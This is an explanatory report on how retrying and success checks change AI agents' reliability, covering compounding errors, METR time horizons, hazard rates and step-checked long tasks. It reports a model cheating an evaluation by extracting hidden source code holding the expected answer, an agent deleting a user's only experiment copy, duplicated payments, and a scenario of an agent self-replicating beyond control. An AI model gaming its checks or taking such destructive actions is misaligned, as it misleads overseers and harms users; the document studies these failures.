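# Retrying, success signals and the reliability of AI agents

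## What does an agent gain by knowing whether an attempt worked?

AI agents, which are software systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, are unreliable. The same agent can fail at a task on one run and succeed on the next. Retrying takes advantage of that variation, since an agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries will very probably succeed at least once in several hundred. But that success is usually useful only if the agent or the person running it can recognise it among the failures.

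Being able to try many times and recognise which attempt worked affects how reliable agents can become. It also affects how dangerous they can become, because an agent's success rate on a single try may badly understate what it can accomplish in three hundred.

### Agents, attempts and checks

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev et al., 2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can make plans to achieve goals, adapt during multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, and interact with its environment, all with little or no human oversight. Interaction matters for retrying because it can show the agent whether an attempt worked. For example, an agent that runs a program finds out whether the program crashed, and one that submits a web form gets back a confirmation page or an error.

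An *attempt* is one complete try at a task, or at a single step that the agent can repeat by itself. The *per-attempt success rate*, p, is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Success depends on what actually happened, which can differ from what the agent reports. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a testing guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

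A *success signal* is information the agent receives about whether an attempt or a step worked. It typically comes from a *check*, which is any procedure that accepts or rejects an attempt. Research papers mostly call this a "verifier", and Anthropic prefers "grader". Examples include a query to the reservation database, a unit test (a small program that runs a piece of code and compares the result with the right one), and a second AI model that judges the work.

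A check can pass a failed attempt or reject a successful one. The *false acceptance rate*, f, is the probability that it passes a failed attempt. The *true acceptance rate*, t, is the probability that it passes a successful one, so it wrongly rejects successful attempts with probability 1 − t. A perfect check has t = 1 and f = 0. An agent that wrongly rejects a good attempt loses some time and tries again, but one that wrongly accepts a bad attempt stops with the wrong result. Most real checks are imperfect, and false acceptances in particular limit what retrying can achieve, but the basic arithmetic is easier to follow with a perfect check.

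### The arithmetic of retrying

Suppose every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and that no attempt influences another. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², and N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is whatever remains:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, an agent that retries until it succeeds makes 1/p attempts on average, including the successful one. Call this average E. The agent always makes one attempt. With probability 1 − p that attempt fails, and the agent is back where it began, with an average of E attempts still to go. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p.

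If p = 1%, the first success takes 100 attempts on average, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is only 63%, because a few very long runs of failure pull the average up. The chance reaches 50% at 69 attempts, 95% at about 300 and 99% at 459. As a rule of thumb, when p is small, about 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of success, so an agent that succeeds one time in a thousand needs roughly 3,000.

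The formula describes one task. The corresponding measure for a collection of tasks is *coverage*, or pass@k, which is the share of tasks for which at least one of k attempts is correct. In *CUA-SWE*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to repair faulty software while watching it run. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of the 29 tasks that involved games at the first attempt, 17 within two attempts and 18 within three.

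The formula can overestimate the gain from retrying when tasks differ in difficulty, as those numbers also suggest. Eleven out of 29 is a success rate of 38%, and if every task had the same p, the formula would predict about 18 solved tasks after two attempts and 22 after three. The second attempt came close to the prediction, but the third added only one task. With only 29 tasks, chance may account for some of the shortfall, but the pattern is familiar. Early attempts solve the easier tasks, and the remaining ones have a much lower p than the average. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found a larger gap with an older and weaker model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on 128 mathematics problems. The model solved a problem 27% of the time on average, which would imply 96% coverage at ten tries if the problems were equally hard. Coverage calculated from the measured success rate for each problem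 was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) states the general result that putting the average difficulty into the formula overstates coverage, even when the attempts at each task are independent. It also says that the formula does not cover an agent that changes its information or procedure after each try. Such an agent may do better than the formula predicts if it learns something, or worse if it builds on a mistake. The formula is therefore safe to use only on one task at a time, with that task's own p, and if that p is zero, no number of attempts helps.

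A more serious gap is that the formula gives the probability that at least one attempt succeeds, but not the probability of finding a successful one. Iyengar calculates the chance of ending up with a correct result as the probability that a correct candidate exists, multiplied by the probability of selecting it given that it exists. The agent with p = 1% has a 95% probability of at least one success in 300 attempts. But if it has to hand in one result and cannot tell which attempts worked, it can only pick at random, and a random pick is correct with probability 1%, the same as if it had tried once.

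*Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this in which successes are plentiful. If an agent proposes options at random from a thousand, only one of which is bad, almost every proposal is good. But the proposals look the same whichever option is bad, so generating more of them never reveals which one to avoid. That knowledge has to come from somewhere else, such as a test or a reviewer who knows something relevant.

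### What the agent does with the signal

The simplest benefit is that the agent can stop at its first success. If each attempt has a 1% chance of working, an agent needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of at least one success. Without feedback, it has to make all of them. If it learns of each success immediately, it makes about 95 attempts on average, with the same limit of 300 and the same chance of success.

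An agent gains more from knowing which result to keep, because without that knowledge extra attempts may not help at all. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) ran language models up to 10,000 times per problem and compared tasks with and without an automatic check. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults that come with unit tests, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, and the full increase was usable because the tests identified the working fixes. Mathematics word problems had no such check. The share of problems for which another model produced at least one correct answer rose from 79.8% with 100 attempts to 95.3% with 10,000, but the usual ways of choosing an answer without a check, such as taking the most common one, improved only from 38.7% to 39.8%, so nearly all the new correct answers went unused.

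Partial knowledge of whether an attempt worked still provides part of the gain. Sunkaraneni and colleagues had GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, work on a related set of software faults. A single run solved 67.0% of them, and at least one of eight runs was correct for 79.0%. A selection procedure that compared the candidates without access to the final tests reached 76.4%, a little over three quarters of the possible improvement over a single run.

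Neither of these uses makes the task itself easier, but a signal that arrives partway through can, because it lets the agent keep a finished step and build on it. For example, a combination lock might have three dials with ten positions each. If each dial clicks at the right position, the agent can set the dials one at a time, which takes at most 10 trials per dial and 30 in total. If the dials are silent and only the full combination opens the lock, the agent may have to try all 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations. Each additional dial adds ten trials to the maximum for the first lock and multiplies the maximum for the second by ten.

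The example comes from *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962), which describes a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred positions. If each dial clicks when it reaches the correct position, opening the safe takes about 500 trials on average. Without the clicks, it takes fifty billion billion. Simon compared the clicks to the signs of progress that help a person looking for a mathematical proof decide which lines to pursue and which to abandon.

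The silent lock also gives a success signal, because it opens when the combination is right. This is an *end check*, made only when the whole task is finished, whereas the clicking lock provides a *step check* after each part. An agent can know for certain when it has opened either lock, but its search is more than thirty times as long with the silent one. The click's usefulness also depends on two features of the lock that many real tasks lack: the right position of one dial does not depend on the others, and a dial stays put while the agent turns the next one. If turning the second dial could move the first, a click would be much less useful.

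The earlier formula applies to an agent with no memory that spins the dials at random. Each clicking dial has p = 1/10, so the agent needs 10 trials on average for each, or 30 in all. The silent lock has p = 1/1,000, so the agent needs 1,000 trials on average. An agent that remembers which positions it has tried needs at most 30 trials with clicking dials and at most 1,000 with the silent lock.

A signal may also carry detail about what went wrong, but the evidence that this helps the agent decide what to change is mixed. Li and Li (2026), in *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight*, tested it on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. For each of 167 difficult problems, they took one failed proof and gave the model Qwen3.6-27B four new attempts under various instructions. The model solved 45 problems when asked only for a correct and complete proof,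 18 when also shown its failed proof, and 40 when shown both the failed proof and Lean's error message.

The error message raised the result from 18 to 40, but mostly by undoing the harm of showing the model its own mistake. Starting afresh did at least as well. A second model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, solved 34 of 137 problems with fresh attempts but only 12 when shown the failed proof and the error message. Copying appears to be part of the reason, since about 61% of this model's new attempts reproduced the failed proof when it was shown. Both models are small, and Qwen ran with its reasoning mode switched off, so the result may not carry over to the strongest agents. In every version of the experiment, Lean's pass or fail verdict identified the successes, and it remained just as useful even where the error message brought no advantage over a fresh start.

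### A strong claim and a weaker one

In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan gives two conditions under which an organisation can get more of a task done by using more computation. (LLMs are large language models, the systems inside current agents.) The agent must be able to search through possible solutions without human help, and it must have a fast, accurate way to verify its solution that also needs no human involvement. A blunt generalisation is that retrying helps only if the agent gets a success signal.

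The strong form of the claim holds for any task where the agent must submit a single result, as the random pick from 300 attempts shows, but it does not hold for every task. A gardener who sows 300 seeds, each with a 1% chance of sprouting, has a 95% chance of getting at least one plant without knowing in advance which seed will sprout. The success takes effect by itself, and the failures do almost no harm. Some agent tasks work the same way, and for them *blind repetition*, making many attempts without learning which of them worked, can be worthwhile.

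Even a clear signal may not be enough. Heelan points out that in some settings a wrong action ends the search permanently, for instance when someone notices the agent and shuts it out. After such a *terminal failure*, the agent cannot make its remaining 299 attempts.

These cases better fit a weaker claim, that a success signal makes retrying more valuable. How much more depends on how accurate the signal is, how early in the task it arrives, what resources it takes to obtain and whether a failure leaves room for another attempt. Without a signal, retrying helps only where a success takes effect without being recognised and failures do little harm. The following sections test both claims. One clear case where blind repetition helps would refute the strong claim as a universal rule, though it might still be a good approximation for most of the tasks that people worry about. The weaker claim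 is harder to refute, and is interesting mainly for how large the effects are.

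## Why are compounding errors thought to limit AI agents?

An agent that makes many attempts needs only one to succeed, but within each attempt it may need to get every step of a long task right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and the agent cannot fix a failed step, it finishes a 20-step task 36% of the time and a 100-step task less than 1% of the time. People who doubt that AI agents can carry out long tasks often rely on this calculation.

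### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, put forward the best-known version in 2023. It concerns the way large language models write. They produce text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), and each new token depends on the ones before it. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers. A text of n tokens then stays inside that set with probability

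P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the chance of error at each token, e, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct about once in 23,000 tries. LeCun concluded that this flaw is inherent in writing token by token, and that only a major redesign would remove it.

The formula allows the set to contain many correct answers. But it assumes that errors are independent, that they are equally likely at every token, and that they cannot be corrected, so a text that leaves the set never returns.

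The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful because errors tend to cluster on hard questions. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of its questions and has e = 2% on the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, but it gets 57% of its 100-token answers right, instead of the 37% it would get if e were 1% on every question. Clustering doesn't help on the hard questions, where the model is right only 13% of the time.

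Critics mostly disputed the assumption that errors can't be corrected. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can write a wrong result and then correct it. Its chance of ending with a correct answer can therefore rise as the text gets longer, which contradicts the formula.

LeCun's defenders have a better argument than the formula, which is that a model's mistake becomes part of what it reads next. If people rarely make that kind of mistake, the training data contains few examples of text that continues from it, so the model's next choice is more likely to be wrong. For example, a model that loses track of one chess piece may choose its next moves for a position that is not on the board. How much this matters depends on training. Written text contains many spelling mistakes followed by normal sentences, so a model can easily learn to continue normally after one, but it contains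 far fewer records of long projects that went wrong halfway and recovered. Training by trial and error can fill some of that gap, because the model then practices continuing from its own mistakes.

The formula also gives no prediction without a measured value of e. If errors could not be corrected, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task would need an e of about seven in a million to succeed half the time. Agents that complete tasks of that size must either have a tiny error rate or survive most of their wrong tokens. Either way, writing token by token does not rule out long tasks. Errors could still compound over larger units, such as the stages of a software project.

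### Measuring long tasks

The main evidence on those larger units comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), its researchers assembled 170 tasks and estimated how long each would take a skilled person. The shortest 66 take between 1 and 30 seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Most of the others are software tasks that take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems that take eight hours each.

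Professionals with an average of about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, and METR based each task's length on how long the successful attempts took. Each AI agent tried each task about eight times, and an automatic scorer marked every run as a success or a failure. For each agent, Kwa and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve that relates the success rate to the logarithm of the task's length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the agent's *time horizon*. It is the time people need for the tasks, and agents usually finish much faster.

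Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the study, had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only about 15 minutes at an 80% success rate. The 50% horizon of the leading models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019.

Kwa and colleagues credited the growth to improvements in reasoning, tool use, reliability and the ability to adapt to mistakes. To check the last of these, they sorted 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1 by cause of failure. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that did not work, and o1 only twice. But o1 failed 16 times by giving up early or submitting work without checking it, compared with 8 times for GPT-4. The comparison is loose because o1's failures came from harder tasks, but it suggests that agents' ability to repair errors changes from one model to the next.

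Horizons have since become much longer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026). Citing the news site The Information, Faisal reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Progress has been uneven. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

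### Ord's half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a very simple explanation of METR's original curves. It uses the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Ord measured the stretch in minutes of human working time and supposed that the hazard rate stays constant throughout. Success then falls with task length in the way that a radioactive material decays:

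S(t) = (1/2)^(t/T)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks of length t, and T is the 50% time horizon, which acts as a half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent with a one-hour horizon succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. As Ord points out, this explains why an agent that can do a day's work cannot simply do it twice. If it has a 50% chance of completing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

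On this model, agents are highly reliable only on much shorter tasks. The same agent reaches an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to 19 minutes, 90% on those up to 9 minutes and 99% on those up to 52 seconds. The predicted 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon. METR's estimate of this ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

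One would expect a constant hazard rate if a long task were a chain of subtasks, each with its own risk, and any one failure ruined the whole task. Ord therefore read the fit as indirect evidence that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People did not fit the pattern as well. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that take 1.5 hours, so a constant hazard rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their success rate was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, though pooling people of different abilities could produce the same result.

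Even with a constant hazard rate, compounding errors don't permanently limit the length of tasks an agent can complete. Halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every level of reliability, so if the horizon doubles every few months, the hazard rate is halving just as often. Under Ord's formula, an agent with a 50% horizon of a 40-hour work week has a 99% horizon of about 35 minutes.

### A hazard rate that falls

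Ord gave up the constant hazard rate in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a reanalysis that Gus Hamilton had made in January. Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail. It adds one number to Ord's formula, the shape parameter k:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/T)^k)

If k = 1, this is Ord's original model. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises as the task goes on, as it does for a machine that wears out. If k is below 1, the hazard rate falls, so an agent that has got through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in the next minute than it was in the first.

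Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI models, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, so Ord did not treat the better fit as decisive. Ord was persuaded by the finding that every model's k was below 1 by a statistically significant margin.

The difference is large on long tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon and k = 0.7 would complete a four-hour task about 16% of the time, since 4^0.7 is about 2.64 and (1/2)^2.64 is about 0.16. With a constant hazard rate, it would succeed 6% of the time.

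| Task length | Constant hazard (k = 1) | k = 0.7 | k = 0.37, as for people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 84% | 77% | 66% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 32% | 41% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16% | 31% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 5% | 22% |

An agent with a lower k does worse on tasks shorter than its horizon, so a lower k is not better overall. With k = 0.7, the agent reaches a 99% success rate only on tasks of up to about 9 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard rate. A lower k therefore weakens the claim that agents cannot finish long tasks, but strengthens the claim that they are unreliable on short ones.

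Ord also notes that k hardly changed as AI models improved. Their longer horizons came from a lower hazard rate throughout the task, and their curve still differed in shape from the human one.

### Recovery, or a mix of easy and hard tasks

The hazard rate could fall because agents recover from their errors, for instance if an agent gets better at fixing its own mistakes in a project as it comes to understand the project. But a mix of easy and hard tasks also makes the hazard rate fall, even if agents never recover, so a falling rate doesn't by itself show that they do.

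Suppose that half of all tasks are easy for an agent, with a half-life of four hours, and the rest are hard, with a half-life of 20 minutes. In both groups the hazard rate is constant and every error is fatal. The agent succeeds at 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 12.5% of the hard ones, or 48% overall. At four hours it succeeds at 50% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. A single constant hazard rate fitted to the one-hour result would predict about 5%. The overall hazard rate falls only because the successes on long tasks come almost entirely from the easy group.

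METR's success curves cannot distinguish these explanations. They are based on whether runs succeeded on different tasks of different lengths, and don't show when errors occur within a task or whether the agent repairs them. A "hazard rate that falls as the task goes on" is therefore an inference from how agents do on short tasks and on other, longer ones.

Repeated runs of the same task show that agents consistently succeed at some tasks and consistently fail at others, even when the tasks are of similar length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. If a model's chance of success depended only on a task's length, about 60% of its sets of runs on a task should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar pattern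 for GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every one of those tasks, six runs would all have the same result only about 3% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks 2 to 30 minutes long are nearly equally difficult for AI models. In a survival curve, this looks like a very low hazard rate over that range, but the pattern may only reflect which tasks METR included.

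The best evidence for recovery comes from what agents do during a run, such as o1's lower tendency to repeat failed actions. So both explanations have some support, but nobody has measured how much each contributes. A better test would lengthen a task while keeping each step equally difficult, and record every error and repair. The answer affects how to improve agents, because an agent that can recover benefits from learning early that a step has failed.

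### Where the measurements run out

METR's tasks suit agents in that they have clear success criteria that a program can score. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as an unfamiliar situation or a limited resource. The average score was 3.2 and no task scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Each additional point was associated with a success rate roughly 8% lower than expected from the task's length. Agents had particular trouble when they lacked clear feedback or had to seek out information. Success rates on these tasks are therefore a weaker guide to how agents perform when they cannot easily tell whether they are succeeding.

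An automatic scorer is also a check, and it can mark a failed attempt as a success. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than with any public model it had tested on the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Other models are affected too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that, on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate.

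The human times are also uncertain, especially for long tasks. METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January. Of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than any single horizon.

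Horizons may also be far shorter in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style estimates derived from a general index of AI capability. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

These data cannot measure very high reliability. METR said in a January 2026 note that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would appear to succeed only 98% of the time. Estimates of the 99% horizon therefore depend more on the choice of curve than on the measurements. METR's own curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's, but Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only one twentieth as long. METR also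 warned that even the 80% horizon is not fully independent of the 50% one, since both come from a curve with two parameters. This weakens Ord's original comparison of the two horizons.

### From unreliable agents to dangerous ones

It is easy to extend these results to AI risk. Kwa and colleagues open their study with the concern that sufficiently capable AI systems could carry out dangerous and highly complex actions, such as developing weapons or copying themselves outside human control. An agent that wanted to keep running on its own servers would have to obtain access and money, set up the copies, keep them working and avoid notice throughout. If each stage can fail and no failure can be undone, the chance of completing the plan shrinks with every stage. On this view, an agent that is unreliable at long tasks cannot sustain a long harmful plan, and its time horizon indicates the length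 of the plans people need to worry about.

The argument was more reassuring when horizons were about an hour. Under Ord's original formula, an agent with a one-hour horizon has a 0.4% chance of completing a plan that would take a person eight hours. An agent with a horizon of one work week has the same chance of completing an eight-week plan, but a 50% chance of completing a one-week plan.

A time horizon also describes a single attempt. An employer who wants to delegate work needs to know what an agent can do 99% of the time. But if an attacker can try again after each failure, a 1% success rate may be enough, because a few hundred independent attempts would very probably include a success. With a one-hour horizon and a constant hazard rate, the success rate falls to 1% for tasks of about 6.6 hours. With k = 0.7, it falls to 1% at about 15 hours.

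As with any retrying, the 1% must be the agent's chance of success with the particular plan it is trying, not an average over easy plans and impossible ones. Six failures in METR's tests do not show that a task is impossible for an agent, since an agent with a 10% chance of success on each attempt fails six times in a row more than half the time.

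## How does feedback at each step change the odds of finishing a long task?

An agent that restarts its plan after every failure throws away the steps that worked. If it can check each step as it goes, it only has to repeat the one that failed. Retrying this way can let an agent usually finish a task that it would almost never finish in one pass.

### The odds with and without step checks

Suppose a task has n steps, each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p, and no attempt influences another. Without checks, the agent makes one attempt at each step and carries on whatever happens. It finishes correctly only if every attempt succeeds:

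P(success) = p^n

LeCun's argument relies on this kind of compounding. Now add a perfect check after each step and allow up to r attempts at it. The step fails only if all r attempts fail, which has probability (1 − p)^r, so the chance of completing all n steps is

P(success) = [1 − (1 − p)^r]^n

If each step of a 32-step task has an 80% chance of success, an agent that makes a single unchecked pass finishes the task about 0.08% of the time. With three checked attempts per step, it finishes 77% of the time.

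| Attempts allowed per step | Chance of completing a step | Chance of completing 32 steps | Task length at which success falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.08% | 3 steps |
| 2 | 96% | 27% | 17 steps |
| 3 | 99.2% | 77% | 86 steps |
| 4 | 99.84% | 95% | 433 steps |
| 5 | 99.97% | 99% | 2,166 steps |

The agent is equally skilled in every row. Each extra attempt cuts a step's failure rate to a fifth, so the agent can handle tasks about five times as long.

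### Checking every step or only the end

An agent with unlimited retries and perfect checks always finishes eventually, but the amount of work depends on when it checks. If each step succeeds with probability p = 0.8 and the agent checks every step, a step takes 1/p = 1.25 attempts on average, so 32 steps take 40. If the agent checks only at the end, it has to run all 32 steps before it can detect a failure, and it needs 1,262 full runs on average, or about 40,000 step attempts.

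Step checks help because the agent learns of failures early and keeps the steps it has finished. The second benefit is much larger. Suppose the agent learns of each failure immediately but has to start again from the first step. It then needs (1/p^n − 1)/(1 − p) step attempts on average, or about 6,300 in this example. Learning of failures early makes the search about six times shorter, and keeping finished steps makes it another 160 times shorter.

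The agent can get most of this benefit with less frequent checks. If it checks after every m steps and repeats only those m steps when the check fails, it needs n/p^m step attempts on average.

| Steps between checks | Average step attempts for the 32-step task |
|---|---|
| 1 | 40 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 4 | 78 |
| 8 | 191 |
| 16 | 1,137 |
| 32 (end check only) | about 40,000 |

Checks also cost something. If one check costs as much as ten step attempts, the cheapest interval in the table is every four steps.

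Step checks also limit the effect of a single difficult step. If one of the 32 steps succeeds only 1% of the time, an agent with step checks needs about 139 step attempts on average instead of 40. With only an end check, the average rises from about 40,000 to 3.2 million, because the agent has to complete the difficult step and all the others in the same run.

### When the check is wrong

Suppose the step check passes every good step but also passes 5% of failures. Out of 100 attempts, 80 succeed and 20 fail, and the check passes one of the failures. So one in 81 passed steps is wrong, or about 1.2%. If every step has to be right, the 32-step task succeeds (80/81)^32 ≈ 67% of the time. More retries don't help, because the agent doesn't repeat a step that passed.

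Errors still compound, but at 1.2% per step instead of 20%. With the same check, a 320-step task would succeed only about 2% of the time, so longer tasks need more accurate checks.

An end check with the same 5% false acceptance rate would do far worse. Almost every complete run fails, so only about 1.6% of the runs it accepted would be correct. But an end check may be much more accurate than a step check, because it is often easier to test whether a finished program works than to judge whether an early design decision was right.

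In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) measured how false reports affect an agent partway through a task. They used AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps, and froze each run just after the agent changed a database. They then varied whether the change had taken effect and whether the agent's record reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from there.

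False reports of success lowered the models' completion rate more than false reports of failure did. When the change was missing, the models completed the whole task 45% of the time after an accurate report of failure, but only 28% of the time after a false report of success. When the change was in place, a false report of failure lowered the completion rate from 49% to 38%.

A report can also be accurate but confirm only that a command ran, not that it was the right command. In another test environment, agents declared 1,074 tasks finished, but in 393 of them the agent had saved a wrong value and received confirmation of the save.

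### Steps that cannot be undone

The formula for step checks assumes that the agent can try again after a failed attempt. The risk of failure still compounds across steps that allow only one attempt. If four of the 32 steps are like this, the agent's chance of finishing is at most 0.8^4 = 41%, however many retries it gets on the other 28. With eight such steps, the limit is 17%.

A small risk at every step has a similar effect. Suppose a fraction d of failures are terminal and the agent can retry after the rest. Each step then eventually succeeds with probability

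p / [p + (1 − p)d]

If 5% of failures are terminal, the 32-step task succeeds 67% of the time, the same as when the check passed 5% of failures. In both cases, retries leave one failure in 20 uncorrected. If 10% are terminal, the task succeeds 45% of the time.

Agents sometimes take irreversible actions that the task doesn't require. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer terminals and science. They flagged 65 unsafe actions, all unnecessary for the task, and judged 75% of them irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The run still passed the end check.

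Retrying can also do damage when the first attempt worked but the agent doesn't know it. An agent might make a payment, lose the connection before the confirmation arrives, and pay again. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open models in this situation across 12 business workflows. The models completed 84% of trials under normal conditions. When the confirmation went missing, they recovered in only 47% of the trials they could otherwise complete. Simple retrying duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Tests with commercial models showed the same gap between normal performance and recovery.

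Part of the remedy was in the services the agent used. Some services recognised a repeated request by its identifying key and ignored the duplicate, which raised recovery from 40% to 100% for subscription renewals. Services can be designed so that repeating a step is harmless, and then wrongly rejecting a good attempt only wastes time.

### Does the compounding formula fit agents with checks?

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra of the compounding argument but asks whether its assumptions hold for systems guided by checks. ("Autoregressive" means writing token by token.) Miranda compares the usual formula, in which errors are independent and permanent, with a model that has two states, on track and off track. In the second model, an agent that goes off track has some chance of returning at each later step, for instance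 because a checker rejects its work and it goes back.

The difference can be very large. Let e be the chance of going off track at each step and c the chance of returning. After n steps, an agent that started on track is still on track, or back on it, with probability

c/(c + e) + [e/(c + e)](1 − e − c)^n

If c = 0, this is (1 − e)^n, the original formula. With e = 1% and no recovery, the agent has almost no chance of being on track after 1,000 steps. If it also has a 10% chance of getting back on track at each step, its chance of being on track settles at about 91%, however long the task is.

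Miranda proposes fitting both models to success rates measured at different lengths, but reports no measurements. If the two-state model fits better, whether a system has checks matters more than how the model generates text.

In data from Rahman and colleagues, human annotators labelled each step in the software and terminal runs as correct or incorrect. After a correct step, the next was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in terminal tasks. After a wrong step, the next was wrong 40.4% of the time in software engineering and 58.1% in terminal tasks, so errors are far from independent. An early error may cause later ones, but difficult tasks would also produce clusters of errors, and these figures don't show how much of the clustering comes from each.

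A software agent took a correct step after a wrong one about 60% of the time, but a correct step can follow a mistake without repairing its effects. In runs that contained a mistake, agents solved only 30.5% of the tasks. A two-state model fitted to the step labels alone would therefore greatly overestimate how well agents recover.

Feedback appears to explain part of the difference in success rates between types of work. Software agents overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests exposed errors the agents had missed. Terminal agents usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time, which Rahman and colleagues attribute to poorer feedback from the environment. The tasks also differed in other ways, including difficulty, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

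### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most extreme demonstration of correction at each step. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. The player moves disks between three pegs, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and MAKER made every one correctly. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a separate reasoning phase.

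MAKER gave each move to a fresh call of the model, which received only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. It had no check that could tell a right move from a wrong one, and used voting instead. The system collected independent answers until one led every other by k votes, and discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. If the right answer comes up with probability p and all the wrong attempts agree on one alternative, the right answer wins the vote with probability

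p^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k]

If the model makes one error in 1,000 moves, it has almost no chance of finishing a million-move task without voting. Requiring the chosen move to lead by three votes, as MAKER did, cuts the error rate to about one in a billion moves, and the whole task then succeeds about 99.9% of the time.

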